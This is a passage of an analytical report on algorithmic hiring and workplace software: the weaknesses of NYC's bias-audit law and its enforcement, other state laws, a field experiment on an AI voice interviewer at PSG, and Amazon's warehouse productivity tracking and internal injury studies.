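The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its rules. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

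Coverage therefore depends on how the employer uses the software as well as on the software itself. An employer that interviews only applicants the software labels "strong" needs an audit. Another employer could buy the same product, give the label 40% of the weight and work experience 45%, and need no audit.

An independent auditor must have tested a covered tool for bias within the year before an employer uses it, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023). The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as a disability law, requires an alternative. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers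 responded to the law, puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

### What an impact ratio leaves out

The auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool selects 30% of that group and 20% of another, the second group's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool.

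The same tool can also produce a much better figure. The rules let employers that use the same developer's model pool their data, as long as each contributes some. If nine other employers of the same size pass 30% of both groups, the pooled rates are 30% and 29%, and the ratio is 0.97. Applicants to the tenth employer would see this reassuring ratio, even though most of the data behind it comes from other employers.

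Tools that score people instead of passing or failing them raise another problem. The auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but the gap between groups can be wider among the top scorers. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and 550 people in one group and 450 in the other score above the median. The ratio is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of all applicants, it will interview about 122 people from the first group and 78 from the second, a ratio of 0.64.

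Applicants can decline to state their race or sex, and the auditor then has to leave them out of the calculation. In the original example, with 1,000 people in each group, if half of the 800 rejected applicants in the second group had left the question blank, that group's pass rate would rise from 20% to 33%, and the tool would appear to favour the group it puts at a disadvantage. This is an extreme case, but readers could not tell from the published ratio whether it had happened.

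Small samples can make an unbiased tool appear biased. If everyone in two groups of 50 has a 30% chance of passing, the ratio of the lower pass rate to the higher will fall below 0.8 by chance nearly half the time. The rules address this by letting auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that *Null Compliance* examined, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups. But a percentage is a poor test of whether a sample is too small, because an auditor could omit a group of 19,000 from a data set of a million applicants.

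In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also discuss the law's limitations in data reliability and demographic coverage. They work for Eticas, which developed software for complying with the law.

Even an accurately measured ratio doesn't show whether a tool selects good applicants. Software that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1. A tool with a ratio of 0.67 might be measuring a skill that the job requires. The audit also covers only race, ethnicity and sex, so an employer could publish a report showing no disparities for a tool that rejects everyone over 40 or marks down people with a disability.

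### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might spend looking. Across 391 employers they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had a report. The sample was largely companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

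The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have given it too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. But some may never have heard of the law, and some may have commissioned an audit without publishing it. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart because they see nothing in any of them. The researchers call this "null compliance", and it prevents anyone from calculating what share of employers obey the law.

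The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

The published audits probably make hiring tools look better than they are. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, partly because the most successful group in any comparison has a ratio of 1 by definition. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that contained two ratios below 0.8.

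### Why an employer might stay silent

An employer with a poor impact ratio has a good reason not to publish it. Local Law 144 does not forbid a poor ratio, but other laws forbid unjustified disparate impact, and a rejected applicant could use the published statistic to start a lawsuit. No federal rule protects an employer that discloses a disparity to comply with a city law.

A hypothetical example illustrates how strong the incentive not to publish can be. Suppose that publishing a ratio of 0.67 raises the chance of a $5 million judgment by five percentage points, an expected cost of $250,000. If an employer that doesn't publish has a one in 50 chance of the maximum fine for a year, its expected cost is about $11,000. The city would have to catch nearly half of all such employers before publishing became cheaper. An employer can also decide that the law doesn't apply because the tool is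 only one factor among several, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that decision.

Some employers have stopped using the software in response to the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that this happened even without enforcement, and one company told the Cornell team that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether applicants benefit, because nobody has to publish impact ratios for the human recruiters who replace the software.

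*Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says it does with the result, and collecting all the reports in one place. A smaller change that would also help a lot is to require every large employer that uses scoring software to file with the city either an audit or a signed statement of why the law does not apply. Inspectors could then check a sample of the statements, and employers would find a false statement much harder to excuse than a failure to post an audit online.

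### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published its findings in December 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the auditors interviewed officials, read the department's policies, made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, and repeated the department's review of 32 companies.

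The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. It had never investigated why, but one reason may be that 75% of the test calls never reached the department, as DLA Piper reports. In one call, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer. If real callers fared no better, the department received only a quarter of the complaints made by telephone. Many applicants would not have complained in any case, because they had no way of knowing that software had scored them.

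The department had found one problem in its own review of the 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all had published an audit, so the review could not detect employers that had wrongly published nothing.

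*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller, however, concluded that the department was allowed to enforce the law proactively but rarely did.

### What the city has changed

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking of them, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and technical help in judging the reports. It would not study why complaints were so rare or set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, citing limited resources. It also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence because most test complaints had failed to reach the department.

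The city has since given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, was a senior federal consumer protection official and has shown an early interest in algorithmic decisions. He has a Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations, though much of the activity the paper describes concerns prices and subscriptions. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk. The new division could do what the department declined to do in 2025, for example by comparing developers' customer lists with the employers that have published audits.

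### Other routes: Illinois, California, Connecticut and Colorado

Four states have passed rules of their own, and none has copied the compulsory yearly audit:

| | In force | Main requirements for employers | Bias test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | July 2023 | Publish a yearly audit and notify candidates | Required |
| California | October 2025 | Keep automated-decision data for four years | Not required |
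| Illinois | January 2026 | Avoid discriminatory effects and give notice | Not required |
| Connecticut | October 2026, with notices from October 2027 | Answer for the tool's discrimination and give notice | Optional, but can count as evidence |
| Colorado | Due January 2027 | Explain rejections and offer human review | Not required |

Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected characteristic such as race. It also requires notice, but as of June 2026 the state had postponed its rules on what a notice must contain.

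California requires employers to keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). This addresses the missing records that have caused so much trouble in the Workday case, because an applicant who sues can ask for the scores. But nobody has to analyse the scores before then, so a disparity could go unnoticed for years. Under the regulations, puzzle games that elicit information about a disability may also be an unlawful medical inquiry, which matters for products like pymetrics.

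Connecticut does more to fix the incentive. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), widely known as SB 5, using automated technology "shall not be a defense" to a complaint of employment discrimination. A court or the state's human rights commission may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. Testing can therefore help an employer that acts on the results.

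Both provisions took effect on 1 October 2026. The duty to tell applicants about the software, including its trade name and the data it uses, covers tools in use from October 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce this duty. Testing for age bias will be difficult because the same Connecticut statute limits when employers can ask for an applicant's age or graduation date on an initial application.

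Colorado's law focuses on the individual applicant. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI law. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The employer that gave a label 40% of the weight would not be covered by New York's law but probably would be by Colorado's.

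A Colorado employer must describe the software's role in a rejection within 30 days and explain how the applicant can find out the software's name, version and developer. Mobley would have learned from such letters which of his hundred applications an AI system had influenced. Applicants can correct false information about themselves, but not a score or a prediction. Employers must keep records for three years. Holland & Knight (2026) add that the law voids any contract clause that indemnifies a company for its own discriminatory use of such technology. This would rule out some of the agreements between developers and employers described in the previous section.

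Rejected applicants can also ask for a human review. In Colorado, the reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and must not simply defer to the software. But the employer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with 2,400 applicants for one job will probably say that reviewing them all is unreasonable, although only those who ask are entitled to a review, and they may be far fewer.

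## An AI job interviewer tested in a field experiment

A bias audit of the kind New York City requires compares groups of applicants who all went through the same software. It can't show whether those applicants would have done better with a human recruiter. An employer can test that by randomly assigning applicants to the software or a recruiter. PSG Global Solutions did this in 2025 with an AI voice agent that interviews people by phone. PSG is part of the outsourcing group Teleperformance and recruits call centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies.

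### The experiment and its results

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, analysed 70,884 applications that PSG received between 7 March and 7 June 2025 for entry-level customer service jobs paying about $280 to $435 a month. PSG randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applications to the AI agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let another 13,396 applicants choose between the two.

The agent told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics such as work experience and career goals. Applicants then took a test of English and reasoning. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer, so the AI only collected information, unlike pymetrics or Workday's software.

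| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference, percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +1.0 | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +1.0 | +18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +0.8 | +17% |
| Reported gender discrimination (survey) | 5.98% | 3.30% | −2.7 | −45% |

For every 1,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about ten more job offers, ten more people starting work and eight more people still in the job after a month. Allowing for chance, the last figure could be from about 4 to 12.

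The 17% improvement in retention compares everyone assigned to each kind of interview, including the large majority who never got an offer. Among those who started work, 82% were still there after a month in both groups, so the improvement came from more people starting work after AI interviews. That is still a good result, because if recruiters had simply lowered their standards, the additional hires would probably have left sooner.

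The discrimination figures are much weaker evidence. They come from a survey that only 14% of invited applicants completed, and the human-interview group had just 346 respondents. The paper's counts (22 of 346 and 62 of 1,818) give 6.4% and 3.4%, which differ slightly from the percentages it reports. Applicants also can't know how a recruiter judged their recording afterwards. Comparing men's and women's offer rates in the two groups would be a more direct test.

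In a survey after the experiment, 48% of PSG's recruiters predicted that the agent would lower retention, and 13% predicted that it would increase retention. A firm that relied on its recruiters' opinions might have rejected a useful tool.

### What random assignment can and cannot separate

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, and both groups face the same job market in the same weeks. If PSG had instead moved every applicant to AI interviews in March and compared the spring with the winter, a rise in the offer rate from 8.7% to 9.7% could have come from the AI, a new client with urgent vacancies, or a stronger group of applicants. The comparison could not have separated these causes, a problem the San Diego sepsis study also had.

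Random assignment also prevents applicants from choosing their own interviewer. In the group offered a choice, 78% of those who chose picked the AI, and they scored lower in English than those who picked a human (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6). Comparing applicants who chose their interviewer would therefore have made the AI look worse than it was.

However, the experiment changed several things at once. The AI could call at any hour, so among successful remote applicants the median wait for an interview was about 8 hours instead of 12. In *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a podcast episode about the study, the economists Benzell and Fradkin list scheduling among the study's limitations. Recruiters also judged the interviews they conducted themselves, whereas those who reviewed AI interviews had taken no part in the conversation. Some of the benefit may come from separating interviewing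 from judging, which an employer could do without AI. A fourth group, in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided, would have tested this.

Jabarian and Henkel explain the AI's results by saying that it collected better information. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for the recruiters. But recruiters often ended an interview early when an applicant failed a basic requirement, so part of the gap comes from these shortened interviews. The number of topics also no longer predicted job offers once the researchers accounted for test scores and other factors.

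In an updated version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) call the AI's advantage "controlled variance", meaning that its interviews were more consistent than the recruiters' but still adapted to each applicant. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the package worked. The agent also had obvious faults. About 7% of its interviews ended in a technical failure, and in another 5% the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI.

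### After the first month

One month is a short test in an industry where up to 60% of workers may leave within a year. The 2026 version reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. According to Eightfold's *Hiring heroes*, the retention advantage was still 16% to 18% after up to four months. Eightfold, the defendant in *Kistler*, sells its own AI interviewer. Benzell and Fradkin say about 2% of the applicants with human interviewers were still employed 120 days after being hired. An 18% improvement on 2% is fewer than four extra people per 1,000 applicants.

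The study also leaves out what happened to the roughly 90% of applicants who received no offer. As with other hiring data, nobody knows how many of them would have done the job well. Some may have found better work within a week, while others spent months unemployed. PSG already emailed applicants a survey, so it could have sent another three months later asking whether they had found work.

An average gain also cannot show whether the agent treats every group well. If its speech recognition worked poorly for people who stammer, for instance, their offer rate could fall sharply while the overall rate rose by 12%. PSG would have to compare the two interviewers separately for such groups, and it might need several years of applicants to do this for a group that small.

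The researchers' plan, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), is dated the day the experiment began, which made it harder for them to pick favourable outcomes afterwards. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. On 1 August 2025, after the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as PSG's chief AI economist and a five-year research partnership. A study by an independent team at another employer would be a better check than more studies from this partnership.

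Other research covers somewhat different uses of AI. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment that tested online interviews without an interviewer and AI that assesses applicants' answers. Jabarian and Henkel cite a study in which AI callers were worse than humans at collecting debts, so a voice agent that interviews well may still fail at other conversations. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) reviewed 40 works on AI recruitment and found none establishing that AI can safely make the final hiring decision.

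### Why the gain may shrink in routine use

Promising pilots often disappoint when an organisation expands them. The economist John List calls this a "voltage drop", as Collins explains in *John List’s The Voltage Effect*. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, in *The Science of Using Science*, write that people often rely on "blind faith" that a result will hold at scale. On the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains, List contrasts medicine, where a treatment goes through several phases of trials, with social science, where people may act on an idea as soon as a journal publishes it.

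Some of the drop occurs because firms expand tools whose pilots found significant gains, and those pilots tend to overestimate the gain. Suppose many firms run pilots as large as PSG's, and the tool they test really keeps 4 more people per 1,000 in work. Only about half of the pilots will find a statistically significant gain, and the average gain in those pilots will be about 6 per 1,000. If only those firms expand, they will on average see a smaller gain than their pilots found, even though the tool has not changed. This is less of a concern for PSG's result, because chance alone would rarely produce it.

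The first sites are also often the most favourable. The economist Hunt Allcott found this in 111 trials of a programme that sends American households reports on their energy use. Results from the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101, partly because utilities in environmentally minded areas had joined early. PSG included all its applications for the chosen postings, so it did not pick favourable offices within the experiment. But PSG itself may be a favourable site, because it had already introduced AI interviews and it hires large numbers of people for similar jobs using a script.

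Jabarian cautions in *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from his business school, Chicago Booth, that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. Fradkin reacted similarly to the study, raising his estimate of the chance that AI interviews work from 20% to 75% for call centre jobs, but only from 1% to 5% for jobs in general.

Expanding AI interviews to all applicants can also remove a gain that came at other applicants' expense. Suppose a client has 100 vacancies. If AI interviews help some applicants win places that would have gone to applicants with human interviewers, the experiment will show a difference between the groups, but the client will still hire 100 people once everyone has an AI interview. This effect was probably small at PSG, where recruiters applied a quality standard and clients kept supplying vacancies, but many employers hire for a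 fixed number of posts.

Applicants will also change. Few of PSG's applicants had ever spoken to an AI interviewer, so they had little chance to learn how to do well with one. Benzell and Fradkin expect an arms race between AI interviewers and applicants coached by AI. If coaching makes weak applicants sound like strong ones, recruiters will learn less from each interview. An employer could detect this by checking every few months whether interview scores still predict who stays in the job.

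Recruiters may become less careful. During the experiment, they gave less weight to interview scores and more to the English test when the AI had conducted the interview. They also took longer to decide. Among successful remote applicants, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a human. This delay outweighed the time saved by faster scheduling, so the whole process took 22 days instead of 19.

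Jabarian and Henkel estimate that at low wages like those in the Philippines, a human interview costs $2.48 and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03. The AI figures apparently leave out the time recruiters spend reviewing recordings, so even a $1.30 interview might save little if recruiters listened to every interview in full. An employer could make reviews faster and cheaper by having the AI score applicants and asking recruiters only to approve the scores, but this experiment did not test such a system.

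Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up paper in which Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used the experiment's data to model what happens when applicants choose their interviewer and employers treat the choice as a clue to ability. In the model, weaker applicants do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. PSG's remote recruiters could not see whether an applicant had chosen the AI or been assigned to it. A law that gives applicants a right to a human interviewer could require employers to hide this too, but if every applicant chooses, a recruiter who hears the recording can tell which interviewer the applicant chose.

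In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?*, Jabarian says that PSG now uses random assignment to deploy its own AI. This could preserve a comparison group in routine use. If PSG kept 5% of its applicants with human interviewers, it would need about 115,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in retention as large as the one in 2025. At the pace of the experiment, receiving that many would take five months.

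### When many employers share one interviewer

Even a permanent comparison group at each employer would not show whether the same capable applicants were being rejected everywhere. Suppose an AI interviewer wrongly fails 5% of capable applicants. If five employers used different tools whose errors were unrelated, a capable person who applied to all five would have about a one in three million chance of failing every time. If all five used the same tool and it wrongly failed the same people each time, the chance would be one in 20. Each employer would measure the same 5% error rate in either case.

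*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesises that employers whose systems share components will more often reject the same people. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that most organisations lack the resources to build their own systems, which pushes them towards the same suppliers. PSG's agent was already interviewing people for 43 client accounts.

When employers use the same supplier's screening models, applicants might have to apply for more jobs to avoid being rejected every time. Bommasani and colleagues took a random sample of applicants and obtained the scores that 939 of them would have received from 495 pymetrics models. The least successful applicant passed 52. But people don't apply for every job, so the researchers also limited the simulation to jobs connected to each person's real applications. It then took 25 applications to bring the risk of failing every time below 0.1%,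 compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

In the same data, pooling results, as New York's audit rules allow, hid a disparity. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

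*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes that a shared algorithm necessarily shuts people out of every job. If every employer ranks applicants in the same order, the first employers hire those at the top and later ones move down the list. With 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people remain without work whether or not employers share a ranking. A shared ranking determines which ten, and anyone ranked above them gets a job, even after several rejections.

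This objection is good when employers must fill a fixed number of posts from a limited pool, but weaker when they use a cut-off, as pymetrics did and as PSG's recruiters did with their quality bar. Someone below a shared cut-off stays below it no matter how many stronger applicants have found jobs. The objection is also weak when the tool misjudges the same person in every job search. *Algorithmic Pluralism* cites an argument that such exclusion is unfair even if the algorithm is accurate overall.

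The consistency that Jabarian and Henkel see as the AI's main advantage may make this problem worse. Differences between recruiters are mostly noise to an employer, but they give an applicant whom one recruiter has misjudged a second chance with another. PSG kept some of this variation because human recruiters, whose offer rates differed widely, made the decisions, but an employer that let the AI decide would lose it.

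## Amazon warehouses: work rates, injuries and dismissal

Software in Amazon's American warehouses assigns workers their next item, times them, and flags the slowest for possible discipline. Amazon develops the software, uses it, sets the production targets and employs the researchers who study worker injuries. In December 2024 a US Senate committee published parts of two internal Amazon studies that linked fast or repetitive work to injuries. Amazon had rejected the studies' main recommendations, and it disputes the committee's account of both.

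For *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, under its chairman, Bernie Sanders, interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon. Amazon replied that 135 people are about 0.02% of its front-line workforce in the United States, and that it could not check anonymous stories. The internal documents are better evidence than the interviews, because workers who volunteer to speak to such an inquiry can describe how a system operates but not how often it causes problems.

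### How the software sets the pace

In a warehouse with robots, a "picker" stands at a workstation while the robots bring tall containers of goods. A screen shows which item to take, the worker scans it and puts it in a bin, and the next container often arrives straight away. Amazon calls the time between scans "takt time". One worker told the Senate HELP Committee that his takt time had to average 13 seconds or less over a whole shift, including any time he spent stretching or in the toilet. Others reported targets of up to 450 items an hour for picking and 600 packages an hour, or one every six seconds, at a machine that seals envelopes.

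The software also adds up "unknown idle time", the time a worker spends logged off without a valid reason or logged on but inactive. Once this passes an hour in a shift, Amazon calls it "time off task". The definition used to count any unplanned gap of five minutes or more between scans. According to Engadget's *Senate probe*, Amazon changed the policy in 2021 after a newspaper investigation of its injury rates.

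Software can also reduce strain. Amazon says its algorithms now direct workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this has cut the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes a newer AI agent that advises the people who run a warehouse. If such an agent recommends where to put staff, its recommendations should be based on injuries as well as output.

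### From a slow week to a warning

In 2019 The Verge published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon described the system at a Baltimore warehouse. The system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. The warehouse had dismissed about 300 people for that reason in roughly a year. Amazon said at the time that supervisors could override the system.

Amazon gave the Senate HELP Committee a more limited description in 2024. Each week the system compares workers with others doing the same job in the same building, and the slowest 5% may face discipline. Repeated warnings can lead to dismissal, though Amazon says this is rare. The process applies only to entry-level fulfilment centre workers with at least 160 hours' experience. In 2020 a worker also had to be working at less than half the expected rate to face discipline, but it is unclear whether that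 condition still applies. The software still starts the process, and Amazon has not published how often managers cancel a warning.

Amazon says its expectations are reasonable because they reflect what most of the team at a site already achieves. But somebody is always in the slowest 5%, however fast everyone works. If the slowest people speed up or leave, others have to work faster to stay out of the bottom group. A fixed minimum would avoid this, because nobody would be warned if everyone met it.

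According to an idle-time record from December 2023, a worker in Washington State had 48 minutes of unknown idle time in one morning and explained that he or she had gone to the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back, and issued a written warning for the other 34. The human oversight was real, because the manager heard the explanation and could have cancelled the warning, but the worker still had to justify every minute. That is harder when the manager raises the idle time long afterwards, and in two of the records more than ten days had passed. Some workers keep their own logs for this reason.

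### Project Soteria

Amazon's injury rate fell in the spring of 2020 to about 40% below its 2019 level, and the company set up Project Soteria to find out why. The team analysed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks, covering 42 variables such as staffing, the weight workers lifted and disciplinary warnings. It concentrated on two temporary pandemic policies, under which Amazon had stopped disciplining people for working slowly and had given them unlimited unpaid time off.

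The team concluded that both policies had reduced injuries. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed. The team thought stress and fear of dismissal might be the cause. It estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced a full-time worker's chance of reporting an injury by 15%. It asked to keep the pause on discipline and test more generous time off.

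Senior leaders refused. According to the team's August 2020 report, the leaders wanted to prevent injuries without lowering productivity or delaying deliveries. The team then looked for the fastest pace that would not increase injuries. It calculated that pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour, but only with several other changes, including full staffing and over seven times as much unpaid time off. In October 2020 Amazon did reduce the share of workers facing automatic warnings from 5% to 3%, as the team had proposed, but later went back to 5%.

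Soteria's evidence has serious weaknesses. Many other things changed in the spring of 2020, and workers afraid of infection may have avoided the first-aid room, where Amazon logs injuries. Comparing workers with and without warnings doesn't fully solve the problem. Somebody with a sore shoulder may slow down, get a warning, and report the injury a week later. Workers with no time off left may have used it up because they were already in pain. In both cases the injury comes first but could look like an effect of the policy in the analysis.

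In 2021 the team ran a three-month pilot at one warehouse in Washington State, in which pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job. Musculoskeletal disorders, which include strains and back injuries, fell by half. The picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that the drop in productivity may be temporary. Amazon says it has introduced some job rotation, but the committee found no evidence that it made this programme permanent.

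### The second team's analysis

In 2022 the Soteria team proposed slowing the robots so that workers would get 10 to 15 seconds between containers. Amazon asked Core AI, a group of its economists and engineers, to check the analysis. Core AI found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injuries. Faster workers had fewer injuries, and those who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that the slower workers might have less skill and more "frailty", meaning a higher inherent likelihood of injury.

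Amazon calls Soteria "analytically unsound" and says it never used the paper. Austin Nichols, a Core AI economist, testified in a Washington State case that Soteria had not controlled for other possible causes and had not shown that pausing discipline reduced injuries. These objections are strong, and the committee gives them too little weight.

But Core AI's analysis has a similar flaw. It compared a worker's speed and injuries on the same day and could not follow individuals over time, so a worker who slowed down because of an injury would look like a slow worker who got injured. Core AI acknowledged this. It also had no data on the rates Amazon expected, and conceded that high targets might make people rush. Its analysis covered only the proposal to slow the robots, not Soteria's earlier proposals on discipline and time off, which leaders rejected in 2020, citing productivity rather than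 faulty statistics.

Amazon cancelled the pilot on Core AI's advice, although it could have tested which team was right about slowing the robots. The company instead tested more frequent safety meetings for new staff and concluded that these reduced musculoskeletal injuries. If about 6.5 in every 100 workers have a recorded injury each year, a randomised trial of slower robots would need roughly 10,000 workers in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% reduction. It would need more if results varied a lot between warehouses. Few employers have enough workers for such a trial, but Amazon has more than 740,000 in its American warehouses.

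### Project Elderwand

In Project Elderwand, which began around 2021, a team studied how many items a picker can handle in a ten-hour shift before the risk to the lower back becomes too high. The team put the upper limit at 1,940. Pickers averaged 2,398, and at some warehouses they could exceed 3,000.

The team estimated that enforcing the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. It may have assumed that risk falls in proportion to the number of items, since going from 2,398 items to 1,940 is also a 19.1% cut. The team also reported that each additional 100 items raises the risk of injury by 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, the limit would reduce the risk by only 3% to 4%.

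To enforce the limit, the team wanted software to stop assigning work to anyone going too fast and display a break instead. Amazon approved a small preliminary test. The test was mainly meant to check for disruption to operations, and the team wrote beforehand that the sample was too small to show an effect on injuries.

Amazon says that "the pilot showed that the intervention was ineffective" and that it has made other ergonomic improvements, such as adjustable workstations. But its witness in the Washington case explained that the software couldn't enforce the limit. The test therefore didn't show whether fewer repetitions would protect workers' backs. Amazon could have tried the limit again by lowering the expected rate.

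### Which warehouses to compare

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, requires large warehouses to report their injuries and the hours their staff worked. Analysts multiply the injuries by 200,000 and divide by the hours, which gives a rate per 100 full-time workers. Amazon and its critics both use this method, but they compare the result with different groups. These are the figures for 2023:

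| Amazon sites | Comparison group | Amazon | Group | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warehouses | All US warehouses | 6.5 | 4.8 | +36% |
| Warehouses | Sites with 1,000 or more workers | 6.5 | 5.4 | +21% |
| Courier and express delivery | All US sites in that industry | 6.3 | 9.7 | −35% |

(The committee puts the first difference at 31%, which doesn't match its own figures.)

Amazon prefers the second row because its warehouses have 1,400 workers on average. The committee objects that only 168 of the 419 warehouses have at least 1,000. Both can be right, since a few very large sites raise the average. The bigger problem is that Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so the average it compares itself with mostly reflects its own rate. If Amazon's rate were 6.5 and every other large warehouse's were 3.5, the average would be 5.9. Amazon's rate would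 then be only 10% above the average, but 86% above the rate at the other warehouses.

A comparison with other companies' warehouses avoids this problem. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, uses OSHA data for 2024 and finds that Amazon's warehouse injury rate was 66% higher than its competitors'. Even this comparison doesn't show that pace is the cause, because Amazon may handle different goods or record injuries more fully.

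Amazon's courier injury rate compares well with the industry average, but contractors employ most of the drivers who deliver its parcels. Those drivers' injuries probably do not count towards Amazon's rate, whereas the industry average includes drivers at companies such as UPS.

Amazon's warehouse injury rate fell by 27% between 2019 and 2023, from 9.0 to 6.5, but the fall looks large partly because 2019 was unusually bad. Nearly all of the improvement came in 2020, when the rate dropped to 6.6. Amazon argues that speed cannot be the cause of injuries, because injuries fell while its deliveries got faster. It says the faster deliveries came from moving products closer to customers. This is a good answer to the claim that quick delivery must injure people, but it doesn't test Soteria's finding, which concerned how fast each worker handles items.

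Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025. According to the Strategic Organizing Center, the rate across all its American sites was 6.0 in 2024, compared with a target of 3.3. In March 2026 Amazon reported that its worldwide rate had fallen by 14% in 2025 and by 43% over six years. If the American rate also fell by 14% in 2025, it would be about 5.2, still well above the target.

Robots may be changing the kinds of injury as well as the number. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) covers a study that found fewer severe injuries at robotic warehouses but 77% more non-severe ones. This could be because robots do more of the heavy lifting and leave people with faster, more repetitive work.

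### What counts as an injury

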